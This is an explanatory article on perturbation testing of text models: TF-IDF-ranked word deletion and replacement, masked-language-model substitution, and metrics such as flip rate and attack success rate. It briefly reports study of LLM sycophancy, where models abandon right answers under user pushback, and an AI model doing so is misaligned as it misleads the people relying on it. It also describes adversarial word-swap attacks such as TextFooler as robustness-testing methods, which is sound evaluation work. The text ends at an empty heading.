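# Testing text models by removing words ranked by TF-IDF and replacing words with a masked language model

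## What is a perturbation test of a text model?

A perturbation test of a text model compares the model's output on a text with its output on an edited copy. The tester makes a controlled edit, or perturbation, such as deleting or replacing a word, and leaves everything else unchanged, so if the output changes, the edit is the likely cause. Researchers adopted such tests because the usual measure, accuracy on held-out examples, hides much about how a model behaves. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that held-out examples often have the same biases as the training data, so accuracy on them can overstate how well a model will work in practice, and that a single average does little to show where the model fails. Their testing tool, CheckList, instead borrows from software engineering the practice of judging a program only by its inputs and outputs.

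### The models under test

A text classifier takes a text and returns one label from a fixed list. The label may be the sentiment of a film review or the type of a question. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) uses one collection of more than 6,000 questions and 50 question types. Most classifiers also compute a probability for each label, and testers treat the probability of the chosen label as the model's confidence.

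Text models work on tokens, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines as words or parts of words. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rare ones are split into several. In an example from *COMS 4705*, a Columbia University course on natural language processing, "undoubtedly" is one token but "bestest" is several. Deleting one word in a test can therefore remove several tokens, and an unusual replacement word may reach the model as more than one token.

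Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described BERT, a neural network that learns language by filling gaps. They took about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, picked 15 percent of the tokens in each passage at random, hid most of these, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. A model that learns this way is called a masked language model. To fine-tune it into a classifier, a developer adds one output layer and continues the training on labelled examples, which adjusts all of the network's parameters (the numbers that training sets). BERT has 110 million parameters in its smaller version and 340 million in its larger one. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors for any result in the paper, which is probably one reason why so many perturbation tests use a fine-tuned BERT as their subject. A separate copy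 of BERT, without the fine-tuning, can also supply the replacement words for a test.

A large language model continues a text supplied by the user, called the prompt. It predicts the next token from the tokens before it, chooses one, adds it to the end and repeats. Because the output is free text, the tester needs a rule for deciding when two outputs count as the same. The choice of tokens also usually involves chance, so the output may differ between two runs on the same prompt. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, dealt with this by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied what happens when a user disputes a model's answer, and compared every such exchange with a matched control that lacked the user's objection.

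An embedding represents a word or a longer text as a vector, a list of numbers, placed so that similar items tend to lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors *v* and *w*:

$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{v\cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}=\frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Frequent words tend to have longer vectors, and would look similar to everything if we didn't divide by the two lengths. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, build simple vectors by counting how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near a given word in Wikipedia. With these counts, the cosine is 0.996 for "digital" and "information" and 0.018 for "cherry" and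 "information".

### Invariance and sensitivity

In *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) write a classifier as a function *f* and a perturbation as a function *g* that turns a text *x* into an edited text *x\**. The tester compares *f(x)* with *f(x\*)*. This does not require access to the model's internals, so the test works on a commercial model behind a paid interface. Ribeiro and colleagues note that it does not always require labelled texts either, if the tester knows how the two outputs should relate.

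An invariance test changes a text without changing the right answer, so the model's output should stay the same. Ribeiro and colleagues changed place names in tweets to airlines, for instance replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet that asks an airline to be the first to fly there. The tweet's sentiment does not depend on the country, but Google's commercial sentiment model failed 20.8 percent of these tests in late 2019.

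In a sensitivity test, the edit removes or changes information needed for the answer, so the output, or at least the confidence, should change. For example, if two duplicate questions are about the population of England, replacing "England" with "Turkey" in one of them means they are no longer duplicates, and a model that detects duplicate questions should change its label. CheckList puts such cases in a broader category, the directional expectation test, which also includes weaker requirements, such as that adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its predicted sentiment more positive.

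Swapping a place name is thus an invariance test for one task and a sensitivity test for another. The same swap can also serve as either test within a single task. When Ribeiro and colleagues changed a person's name in both questions of a pair, a fine-tuned BERT failed 11.8 percent of the tests. When they changed the name in only one question, so that the questions were no longer duplicates, it failed 35.1 percent. Running only the invariance tests would have made the model look much better. Even a classifier that returns "positive" for every text passes every invariance test on sentiment.

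Large language models raise the same problem. Racharak et al. (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, apply software testing to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and take CheckList as one of their precedents. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, compare the two kinds of test. They edited the statements of 50 programming problems, had models from mid-2025 write the code, and ran it on the test suites for the unedited problems, so code that passed still solved the old problem. Swapping a pivotal word, such as "max" for "min", should have led to a different program, but only 54 percent of the answers stopped passing. That figure may overstate how often the models adapted correctly, since a program can fail the old tests because of an ordinary bug without solving the new problem.

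Their deletion experiment is harder to classify. Removing a tenth of a prompt looks like an invariance test. According to the paper, the models still passed in 85 percent of cases even with 90 percent of the prompt gone, as long as the descriptive name of the function remained. (The methods section describes ten steps that each remove a tenth of the *remaining* tokens, which would leave about a third of the text.) With so little of the problem left, asking for clarification would have been a better response than giving the old solution. Ismailov and Asanova describe the deletions as harmless noise in one place and the high pass rate as over-robustness in another. At some point the invariance test became a sensitivity test, and a tester who deletes words has to decide beforehand where that point is.

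### Fixed edits and adversarial search

A tester can choose an editing rule in advance and apply it once to each text, regardless of how the model responds. Moradi and Samwald used many such rules. One deletes a random word, which can turn "How much was a ticket for the Titanic?" into "How much a ticket for the Titanic?" The results estimate how the model typically behaves under that kind of edit, and the quality of the estimate depends on how closely the rule matches the errors or variations that occur in real use.

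An adversarial search, by contrast, tries many edits on a text to find one that makes the model fail. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes such a search as a goal plus a set of constraints. The goal may be any wrong label or one particular wrong label, and the constraints may require, for example, that the edited text keep its meaning and remain grammatical. A successful search proves that a damaging edit exists, but not that users will often encounter it. Moradi and Samwald exclude adversarial edits because they consider them worst cases that seldom occur in practice.

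A fixed edit and a search over many edits can give very different error rates for the same model. Suppose each possible edit of a text has a 2 percent chance of causing an error, independently of the others. A fixed edit will then cause an error in about 2 percent of texts, while a search that tries 100 edits per text will find at least one error in about 87 percent, because 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87. This calculation is a simplification, because real edits are not independent and a good search does not try them at random.

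### The same label and the same meaning

Changing the review "The acting is superb" to "The music is superb" preserves the label, meaning the correct answer for the task, because a sentiment classifier should call both sentences positive. It doesn't preserve the meaning, since the new sentence praises something else. The same is true of the swap from Cuba to Canada. An invariance test only requires the edit to preserve the label. To show that a model gives different answers to two ways of saying the same thing, a tester needs an edit that also preserves the meaning.

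Preserving a text's meaning is normally a stricter requirement than preserving its label, but Morris and colleagues give an exception. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Whether an edit preserves the label therefore depends on the task as well as the edit. Moradi and Samwald advise checking word-level edits for this, and discarding or relabeling any text whose label no longer fits. Without that check, a model that gives the right answer for a text whose correct label has changed is counted as wrong.

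### Two ways of making the edits

One method chooses words by TF-IDF, a score that is high for a word that is frequent in one text but rare across a collection of texts. *Feature Selection Empowered BERT for Detection of Hate Speech with Vocabulary Augmentation* (2025) describes high-scoring words as valuable keywords. The tester ranks the words of a text by this score, deletes or replaces the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, and runs the model again. Because the scores depend only on word counts, the ranking is the same for every model tested. A ranking by model-based importance, which is the fall in the tested model's confidence when a word is removed, is specific to each model. Words with low TF-IDF scores can still be essential to a text's meaning. For example, "not" tends to score low because it occurs in many texts, but deleting it can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

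The other method replaces words. A masked language model such as BERT proposes or selects words that fit the context, and a filter keeps a substitute only if its embedding is close enough to that of the original word. In *Robustness Tests of NLP Machine Learning Models* (2021), BERT picks the most probable replacement from a set of possible words, and a minimum cosine similarity excludes words that are too distant. The filter is there because a word can fit the context and still change the meaning. For example, *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) notes that "I like the dog" is just as fluent as "I like the cat".

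Writers use "keyword removal" loosely, and it can refer to opposite operations. *TCRA-LLM* (2023) deletes the words that matter least to make prompts shorter and cheaper, ranking them by how far the sentence's embedding moves when a word is removed, not by TF-IDF. *A Simple and Plug-and-play Method for Unsupervised Sentence Representation Enhancement* (2023) masks the words with high TF-IDF values to isolate what the trivial words contribute to an embedding. Only the second method removes keywords. For example, suppose a classifier of medical complaints reads "The surgeon removed the wrong kidney", and the words are scored by TF-IDF on a general collection of English. Without its lowest-scoring words, the sentence might become "surgeon removed wrong kidney", and the classifier should return the same label as before. Without its highest-scoring words, it might become "The removed the wrong",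 and the classifier ought to lose confidence. Deleting low-scoring words tests invariance, so the output should stay steady, assuming those words carry nothing the task needs. Deleting high-scoring words tests sensitivity, so a steady output is a warning sign.

### Accuracy drop, flip rate and attack success rate

Accuracy drop is the accuracy on the original texts minus the accuracy on the edited ones. For a set of texts *D*:

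$$\text{accuracy drop}=\mathrm{Acc}(f,D)-\mathrm{Acc}(f,g(D))$$

Papers differ in the sign they give the drop. Zhang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their figure is usually negative. Zhao and Yang define the drop as above but report decreases with a minus sign.

Flip rate is the share of texts whose output changes after the edit, in either direction:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq f(g(x))]$$

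Suppose a classifier with several labels gets 80 of 100 texts right. After the edit, 10 right answers become wrong, 6 wrong answers become right, and 4 wrong answers change to other wrong answers. The flip rate is 20 percent, but accuracy falls by only 4 points because the 6 newly right answers offset most of the 10 newly wrong ones.

Zhao and Yang found this divergence when they inserted false health claims into prompts. The small language models Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-nano both had flip rates of about 19.5 percent, but accuracy fell by 6 points for Qwen and 8 points for GPT-4.1-nano. They conclude that GPT-4.1-nano lost more correct answers while Qwen moved more often between wrong ones. The flip rates and accuracy drops are not enough to establish this, because Qwen's smaller drop could also mean that it corrected more wrong answers. With 300 questions per model, the 2-point gap also amounts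 to six answers. A count of each kind of change would have shown which explanation was right. Huang and Zhang make a similar complaint about studies of how models respond to pushback from users, because a single flip rate counts corrected mistakes and abandoned right answers alike.

Attack success rate is the share of correctly handled inputs for which adversarial search finds an edit that causes an error, so it doesn't count repairs. Morris and colleagues pair it with after-attack accuracy, the accuracy that remains once every successful edit is in place. A model with 90 percent accuracy and an attack success rate of 80 percent has an after-attack accuracy of 18 percent. Some researchers use "attack success rate" for the share of correct predictions that turn wrong under a given edit, which in the example of 100 texts would be 10 out of 80, or 12.5 percent. *Robust Biomedical Publication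 Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) describes its attack success rate this way and reports 25.41 percent under the most extreme edits. Those edits lowered the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.095.

The success rate of a search also depends on which substitutions its constraints allow. TextFooler, a program that swaps words for synonyms until a classifier fails, had a higher reported success rate than an earlier program, GeneticAttack. But when Morris and colleagues ran both programs' search procedures under the same constraints, GeneticAttack's succeeded more often. TextFooler's higher reported rate had come from its looser constraints on substitutes.

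## How does TF-IDF choose the words to remove or replace?

TF-IDF is short for "term frequency times inverse document frequency", and the score is the product of those two numbers. Term frequency, TF(*w*), is the number of times the word *w* occurs in the text. Inverse document frequency, IDF(*w*), measures how rare the word is in a reference corpus, which is a collection of *N* documents. If df(*w*) is the number of documents that contain the word at least once, then

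$$\mathrm{TFIDF}(w)=\mathrm{TF}(w)\times\mathrm{IDF}(w),\qquad \mathrm{IDF}(w)=\ln\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}(w)}$$

A word that occurs in every document has an IDF of ln 1 = 0, so its TF-IDF score is zero however often it appears in the text. In a corpus of 1,000 documents, a word that occurs in only one of them has an IDF of 6.91. Because IDF is logarithmic, a word's IDF rises by 2.30 for each tenfold drop in the number of documents that contain it.

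Take the sentence "the film was not dull" and a corpus of 1,000 documents with these invented counts:

| Word | Documents containing it | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|
| the | 990 | 0.01 |
| film | 400 | 0.92 |
| was | 800 | 0.22 |
| not | 500 | 0.69 |
| dull | 20 | 3.91 |

Each word occurs once, so TF is 1 throughout and the ranking depends only on IDF, which is calculated from the corpus. The same is true of many single sentences and short prompts. In these texts, "not" ranks below "dull" whenever each appears once, whatever the sentence means. In longer texts, repetition can change the ranking. In a review that mentions "film" five times, "film" scores 4.58 and outranks a single "dull". Six uses of "not" score 4.16 and also outrank it, so negations usually, but not always, get low scores.

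Deleting the three lowest-scoring words, "the", "was" and "not", from "The film was not dull" leaves "film dull", which turns mild praise into a complaint. A sentiment classifier that changes its prediction from positive to negative is right about both texts, but an invariance test would record the change as a failure. The same test would pass a classifier that wrongly kept predicting positive.

Other common words cause the same problem. IDF depends only on how many documents contain a word, and words such as "never", "without", "before", "unless" and "than" appear in all kinds of documents. They therefore score low, even though they change or connect the meanings of the words around them. Without "before", the instruction "take one tablet before food" could also mean "take one tablet after food".

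One remedy is to exempt such words from deletion. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents an IBM library of 68 text edits, one of which drops common stop words (function words such as "the" and "was") but keeps words that express questions, negation or logic. An edit of this kind should turn the example into "film not dull". The library uses a list instead of TF-IDF scores, but a tester can combine the two by ranking the words and skipping any on a protected list. The list has to suit the task, since "before" matters more in a dosage instruction than in a film review. Only human checks can establish whether the shortened texts still mean the same.

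### Variants of the formula

Software libraries compute TF-IDF in slightly different ways, and some of the differences change which words a test deletes.

scikit-learn's *TfidfTransformer*, part of a Python machine-learning library, has an option that adds one to every document frequency. The documentation of text2vec's *TfIdf*, a counterpart for the R language, explains this smoothing as the effect of one extra document that contains every term exactly once. The IDF becomes ln((*N* + 1)/(df + 1)), which moves "dull" only from 3.91 to 3.86. Smoothing matters more for a word that is missing from the corpus. The plain formula would divide by zero, while the smoothed one gives 6.91, the highest IDF possible with 1,000 documents. A misspelling or an unfamiliar name therefore ranks as a top keyword.

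Length normalisation divides every score in a text by the same number, which in text2vec is the number of words by default. This doesn't change how the words in a text rank, but it changes the effect of a fixed cut-off. With the scores in the table, deleting every word that scores below 0.5 removes "the" and "was" and leaves "film not dull". After division by five, "dull" scores 0.78 and every other word falls below 0.5, so the same cut-off leaves only "dull". Deleting a fixed number or share of the words is not affected by normalisation.

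TensorFlow by default computes IDF as 1 + log, which narrows the gap between common and rare terms. The order in the example stays the same, because every score rises by one. But in a longer text that uses "the" three times and "film" once, "the" would score 3.03 and rank above "film" at 1.92. Under the plain formula, "the" would score 0.03 and remain at the bottom. Another option, sublinear scaling, replaces the count with 1 + log(TF), so three occurrences count as 2.10 instead of 3. With both options, "the" would score 2.12 and still outrank "film". Testers need to report the exact formula, because two testers can both delete the lowest 20 percent of words by TF-IDF and delete different words.

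### Deleting from the bottom, from the top or at random

Deleting the lowest-ranked words fails as an invariance test on "the film was not dull", because it removes "not". Deleting the highest-ranked words works better as a sensitivity test. Removing "dull" leaves "the film was not", which contains no judgement, and removing the top three words leaves "the was". A classifier that remains confident on the words left over is relying on something other than the content of the review.

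Random deletion gives a baseline for both. Of the ten ways to delete three of the five words, six remove "dull", three keep "dull" but remove "not", and one keeps both. Random deletion therefore reverses the judgement in 30 percent of cases, while deleting the lowest-ranked words reverses it every time. On this sentence, choosing words by TF-IDF is more likely to produce a misleading invariance test than choosing them at random, because the ranking keeps "dull" and discards "not".

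For a fair comparison, all three procedures should delete the same number of words. Even then, deleting the ten highest-ranked words usually removes more tokens than deleting the ten lowest-ranked, because the highest-ranked words are rarer.

### The replacement rule from Unsupervised Data Augmentation

The best-known rule for *replacing* words by TF-IDF comes from *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019), a paper on training classifiers with few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The method makes an edited copy of each unlabelled text. Its training objective is roughly an invariance test, since it penalises the model when its predictions for the original and the copy differ.

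For most of their text data, they made the copies by translating each text into French and back. Back-translation gives little control over which words are kept, and they saw this as a problem for topic classification, where a few keywords can determine the topic. So they designed a rule that usually replaces words with low TF-IDF scores and keeps those with high scores.

The rule first finds *C*, the highest TF-IDF score in the text. The gap *C* − TFIDF(*xᵢ*) is then zero for the top keyword and large for words near the bottom. With *Z* as the average gap over all |*x*| words of the text, the probability of replacing the word *xᵢ* is

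$$P(\text{replace } x_i)=\min\!\left(\frac{p\,\bigl(C-\mathrm{TFIDF}(x_i)\bigr)}{Z},\,1\right),\qquad Z=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i \bigl(C-\mathrm{TFIDF}(x_i)\bigr)$$

The tester or trainer sets *p*, which controls the strength of the edit. Xie and colleagues used 0.7 for DBPedia, a topic classification dataset based on Wikipedia. In the example *C* is 3.91 and *Z* is 2.76, which gives:

| Word | Gap to the top score | Replacement probability at *p* = 0.7 |
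|---|---|---|
| the | 3.90 | 0.99 |
| film | 3.00 | 0.76 |
| was | 3.69 | 0.94 |
| not | 3.22 | 0.82 |
| dull | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities add up to 3.5, so on average the rule replaces 3.5 of the five words, or 70 percent. This is no coincidence. As long as no probability reaches the cap of 1, the expected number of replacements is

$$\sum_i \frac{p\,\bigl(C-\mathrm{TFIDF}(x_i)\bigr)}{Z}=\frac{p\,|x|\,Z}{Z}=p\,|x|$$

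and *p* is the expected share of words replaced. When the cap applies, the share is smaller. At *p* = 0.9, "the", "was" and "not" all reach the cap, and the expected share is about 80 percent instead of 90.

Dividing by *Z* also cancels any length normalisation, so the replacement probabilities don't depend on that choice.

The TF-IDF rule always keeps "dull", and it replaces "not" 82 percent of the time. If every word had the same 70 percent chance of replacement, "dull" would stay and "not" would be replaced only 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 percent of the time. Both procedures replace the same number of words on average, but the TF-IDF rule produces this damaging combination about four times as often.

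### Where the substitutes come from

After choosing a word to replace, the rule draws a substitute from the whole vocabulary. The substitute should not be a keyword, since a new keyword might change the correct label. Xie and colleagues therefore score each word across the entire corpus and make high-scoring words less likely:

$$S(w)=\mathrm{freq}(w)\,\mathrm{IDF}(w),\qquad P(w)=\frac{\max_{w'}S(w')-S(w)}{Z'}$$

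Here freq(*w*) is the word's total count in the corpus, and *Z′* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

This corpus-wide score ranks words differently from the score within a text. Suppose every word occurs at most once per document, so that freq equals df. *S* is about 10 for "the", 78 for "dull", 347 for "not" and 367 for "film". A word that occurs once in the whole corpus gets about 7. Very common words have a low *S* because their IDF is close to zero, and very rare words have a low *S* because their count is small. Words of medium frequency score highest. If the maximum is 368, the largest value possible under this assumption, the rule is about 14 times as likely to choose "dull" as "not" for a substitute, and a word seen only once is about as likely as "the".

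Most words in a large vocabulary are rare, so the substitute will usually be a rare word. A substitute that occurs in one document of 1,000 has a TF-IDF score of 6.91 once it is in the sentence, compared with 3.91 for "dull". The rule has then inserted a new top keyword, which it was meant to avoid. This could be harmless for topic classification if the other keywords outweigh the new one, but a random technical term can also point to a different topic.

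In *Textual Augmentation Techniques Applied to Low Resource Machine Translation*, Gitau and Marivate (2023) insert the words with the lowest TF-IDF scores over all their sentences, assuming that these words are uninformative and can't affect the correct label. In their English example, "The quick brown fox jumps past the lazy dog" becomes "The quick brown fox leaps over retrorsum the lazy dog". A separate synonym step changes "jumps past" to "leaps over". A reader would be unlikely to call "retrorsum" uninformative, since it is the strangest word in the sentence.

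### Why the rule suits topics better than sentiment

An encyclopedia entry about a beetle might contain "beetle", "species", "larvae" and a Latin family name. These words are all fairly rare in a general corpus, and any one or two of them are enough to identify the topic. Replacing "the", "of" and "is" doesn't make the topic harder to identify, and losing one of the keywords may not either.

Sentiment often depends on a single word, which may be common, and so do answers in tasks that involve logic. For example, whether "all patients recovered" follows from "no patients died" depends on "all" and "no", which would both have low TF-IDF scores in most corpora. Replacing either with a random word can change the correct answer without changing any keyword.

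Even when the task is to classify topics, the rule is only certain to keep the highest-scoring word. In "the film was not dull", that word is "dull". The only word that reveals the topic is "film", and it has a 76 percent chance of being replaced. The rule works better on longer texts with several topical words than on single sentences.

### Good training data can be a bad test

With 140 labelled DBPedia examples, Xie and colleagues' full training method cut the smaller BERT's error rate from 2.58 to 1.33 percent. The larger BERT, trained on all 560,000 labelled examples, had an error rate of 0.64 percent. The smaller BERT's improvement is weak evidence of how often the word replacements preserved the correct label, because training can benefit even from replacements that make the label wrong.

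Lowell, Lipton and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data*, provide good evidence of this. They replaced each word with probability 0.3 by a word drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. On three datasets of film, business and product reviews, training with these copies worked as well as or better than training with back-translations. They also tested random replacement on labelling names in news text. In one sentence, it replaced the names "aitken" and "antoine" with "peripheral" and "51,000", which are not names of people. Training on such copies still helped slightly when plenty of unlabelled text was available. Lowell and colleagues suspect that the false examples make the model rely more on context.

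Xie and colleagues describe a trade-off between diversity and validity, in which larger edits make the training data more varied but are more likely to change the correct label. Some invalid copies are acceptable in training if the finished model does better on real texts, but they are less acceptable in testing, where each one adds an error to the measurement. If a tenth of the edited texts have a different correct label, a perfect classifier will have a flip rate of 10 percent and appear to have a robustness problem.

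Selecting words carefully was meant to reduce such errors. *Selective Text Augmentation with Word Roles for Low-Resource* (2022) criticises methods that edit words regardless of their roles, because they may alter words that indicate the class. TF-IDF accounts for a word's role only crudely, since it captures only roles associated with rarity.

### From training into testing

Other researchers soon applied the rule to tasks less similar to topic classification. *Noised Consistency Training for Text Summarization* (2021) uses it to add noise to articles. *Semi-Supervised Formality Style Transfer with Consistency Training* (Liu, Wang and Okazaki, 2022) uses it on informal sentences that a model learns to rewrite formally, and lists it under "data perturbation" with random deletion and masking.

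Software written to edit training data was easy to reuse for testing, because a function that returns an edited copy of a text works the same way on both kinds of data. *NL-Augmenter* (2021), a shared collection of text transformations, includes a robustness analysis in which the contributors applied their transformations to a random 20 percent of the validation data for several tasks, including sentiment analysis, and compared each model's performance before and after. At least two Python libraries, Manteia and nlpaug, implement the TF-IDF rule. Edward Ma released nlpaug in 2019 to generate training data, and Tran discusses it alongside testing tools such as CheckList.

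The nlpaug function TfIdfAug cites the paper by Xie and colleagues but behaves differently. According to the nlpaug documentation, it can insert or substitute words but not delete them (a separate function deletes words at random), and the user must first train a TF-IDF model. By default it edits 30 percent of the words, up to a maximum of ten. A 20-word text therefore gets about six edits, while a 500-word text gets ten, or 2 percent of its words. If a model seems more robust on long texts under the default settings, the reason may be that TfIdfAug edited a smaller share of their words.

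nlpaug's source code also doesn't guarantee that keywords stay in the text. It makes up to three passes over the text, picking words with probabilities based on TF-IDF. If it still has too few words, it picks the rest at random, regardless of their TF-IDF scores.

The passes also have a bug: the code removes each chosen word from a list while looping through it. This makes it skip the next word and use neighbours' probabilities for later words. Suppose, with the probabilities in the table above, that a pass has just picked "the" and "was". It considers "dull" next, but uses the 0.94 that belongs to "was" instead of zero. So "dull", which the original rule never replaces, can easily become a candidate. Anyone who tests with this function should check which words it changed before interpreting the results. The latest release listed on the library's nlpaug page is from July 2022.

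### The choice of reference corpus

The corpus determines every IDF value, so changing it can reverse the outcome of a test. Suppose the sentence, the formula and the number of deletions stay the same, but the corpus now consists entirely of film reviews, and "film" occurs in 900 of the 1,000 documents instead of 400. The word's score drops from 0.92 to 0.11, below the scores of "was" and "not". The three lowest-scoring words are now "the", "film" and "was", and deleting them leaves "not dull", which preserves the judgement.

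The specialised corpus is the better choice for sentiment in film reviews, because "film" doesn't help separate positive reviews from negative ones, but it would be a poor choice for sorting articles by topic, where "film" should stay in the text. IDF is high for words that distinguish the documents of the corpus from one another, so the scores are most useful when the labels follow similar distinctions. Even with a well-chosen corpus, "not" won't be a keyword if it occurs in half of the documents.

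IDF also depends on what the tester counts as a document. The word "not" may occur in half of full-length reviews but in only 8 percent of single sentences. Treating each sentence as a document would then raise the IDF of "not" from 0.69 to 2.53. Xie and colleagues count TF within a sentence and compute IDF on the whole corpus.

Smoothing ranks words missing from the corpus as top keywords, while nlpaug skips them because they have no IDF value. Both approaches protect new names and misspellings from replacement. However, with smoothing, a test that deletes the highest-ranked words would remove these first, and might measure the effect of removing typing errors.

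### TF-IDF and model-based importance

Model-based importance, unlike TF-IDF, requires running the tested model. *AISA* (2026), which describes an AI assistant for safety in highway construction, uses a common version of the formula. If *k* is the label that the model chose for the text *x*, the importance of the word *wⱼ* is

$$I(w_j)=p_k(x)-p_k(x\setminus w_j)$$

where *x* \ *wⱼ* is the text without that word. A large positive value means the word supported the label, a negative value means it counted against the label, and a value near zero means the prediction hardly depended on it. *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?* (2024), a study of Indic languages, replaces the word with a mask token instead of deleting it. Masking marks the place where a word is missing, while deletion closes the gap, so the two versions can give different scores.

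Suppose a classifier labels "the film was not dull" positive with a confidence of 0.80, and removing "not" lowers that confidence to 0.10. A model-based ranking uses this drop of 0.70 as the importance of "not". It can therefore rank a negation highly even when the word's TF-IDF score is low.

Ranking words by deleting each one in turn takes one run for the original text and one for each deletion, so 1,000 texts of 200 words take 201,000 runs. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *KFS-RAG*, consider this too much computation for long passages. They first make a shortlist from the attention weights, which indicate how much the network draws on each token, and then measure the effect of removing or masking only the shortlisted words. Large language models may not provide a single label probability to compare. *Which Words Matter Most in Zero-Shot Prompts?* (2025) instead replaces or removes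 each word of a prompt and measures how the model's performance on a task changes, which takes a separate evaluation for every version of the prompt.

Model-based importance is also a weak basis for invariance tests, because a tester who removes the words that matter least to the model is almost certain to see no change, even if those words affect the right answer. For example, a classifier that ignores negation might call "the film was not dull" negative with a confidence of 0.90, and with a confidence of 0.92 when "not" is removed. The importance of "not" is then −0.02, so the tester would remove it and the prediction would stay negative. Input reduction, which keeps deleting the word that matters least to the model, deliberately uses this difference between the words a model needs and the words a reader needs.

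A TF-IDF ranking avoids the circularity and makes results easier to compare across models. A tester who can run the extra model queries can compute both the TF-IDF and model-based rankings. If "not" has a low TF-IDF score but a high model-based importance, the tester needs to exclude it from deletion. If both scores are low in a sentence whose meaning depends on "not", the model may be wrongly ignoring the word.

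## What happens to predictions when words are removed?

The words TF-IDF ranks highest may not be the ones that most affect the tested model's prediction, so the result of a deletion test depends on how the tester picks the words. In experiments on trained classifiers, researchers have picked them from stop-word lists, at random, by TF-IDF and by the tested model's own importance scores. Most of these experiments were done from 2018 to 2023 on classifiers that are now old, but testers of newer models still have to work out what it means when a prediction changes or stays the same.

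### Deleting stop words and punctuation

Stop words nearly always have low TF-IDF scores, so deleting them is close to deleting from the bottom of a TF-IDF ranking. Miyajiwala, Ladkat and colleagues (2022), in *On Sensitivity of Deep Learning Based Text Classification Algorithms*, used a stop-word list on four datasets: TREC-6 (questions of six types), SST-2 (positive and negative sentences from film reviews), tweets with three sentiment labels, and BBC News articles on five topics. To simulate removal, they trained classifiers on raw text and tested them on text stripped of punctuation and stop words. To simulate addition, they trained on stripped text and tested on raw text. BERT's accuracy, in percent, was:

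| Dataset | Trained and tested on raw text | Trained on raw, tested on stripped | Trained and tested on stripped text | Trained on stripped, tested on raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-6 | 96.88 | 48.80 | 85.64 | 55.20 |
| SST-2 | 90.94 | 81.79 | 84.11 | 86.82 |
| Tweets | 68.13 | 64.29 | 64.97 | 65.42 |
| BBC News | 98.16 | 92.94 | 97.66 | 97.98 |

Removing words lowered accuracy on all four datasets, by 4 to 48 points. Adding words back lowered it only on TREC-6, by 30 points, and raised it slightly on the other three. It probably didn't fall there because BERT was pretrained on ordinary sentences, so even a version fine-tuned on stripped text can still handle raw text.

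BERT lost only about 1 to 4 points when Miyajiwala and colleagues removed punctuation, expanded contractions and lowercased the text but left the stop words in, so punctuation was not the main cause of the losses. The amount of deleted text doesn't explain the differences between datasets either, since stripping removed roughly half of the tokens in each (39 percent for the tweets and 55 percent for TREC-6). But the TREC-6 questions are short, and standard stop-word lists include "who", "where" and "how", which often reveal the type of question. A news article without its stop words still contains plenty of words about its topic.

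The results are very different when the classifier is retrained after the deletion. In *Stop Removing Stopwords*, Dickinson (2026) classified US Supreme Court opinions with a linear model that uses TF-IDF scores as input. The two tasks were to tell liberal from conservative decisions and to tell whether a decision rested on constitutional law. Dickinson removed the words on three common stop-word lists and retrained the model each time. The F1 score fell in all twelve tests, but only by 0.001 to 0.017. None of the falls was statistically significant, and the tests overlap too much to count as twelve separate pieces of evidence.

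Dickinson then deleted each of about 18,500 words in turn, again with retraining. Deleting "and" raised the F1 score for liberal and conservative decisions by 0.0019, partly because it let the model treat "cruel unusual punishment" as a single feature. Deleting "or" lowered the score by the same amount, although any frequency-based ranking would treat the two words alike. Both effects are about twice the typical measurement error, so they may be real. Nine statistics about the words, including how common they are, poorly predicted the effect of deleting them. Most of the effects were too small to measure reliably, which weakens this result as evidence against TF-IDF.

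### Random deletion with checked labels

Moradi and Samwald chose words at random. Because a deletion can change the correct label, three annotators checked the edited texts, corrected labels where necessary and discarded texts that no longer made sense, until they had 200 usable texts per dataset. With one word missing, BERT's score fell from 90.4 to 75.1 on question types and from 92.2 to 73.7 on film reviews. RoBERTa and XLNet, two successors to BERT, lost between 16 and 20 points on the same tasks. The margin of error with 200 texts is about 6 points, so chance can't explain drops of this size. (The paper describes the reviews as having five sentiment labels, but 92 percent is more typical of the version with two.)

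Annotators checked the shortened texts, so these results are better evidence of a weakness in the models than the stop-word results, where nobody verified that a question without "who" still had a clear type. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the annotators judged whether each text was consistent with an existing label, which is easier than working out the label from the shortened text alone.

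Random deletion leaves more questions unusable as more words are removed. The annotators had to check 221 questions to collect 200 usable ones with one word missing. With up to four words missing, they had to check 435, so more than half were unusable. Without such checks, a test that deletes four words from a ten-word question would mostly measure how models respond to broken questions.

### Swapping the keywords of ten genres

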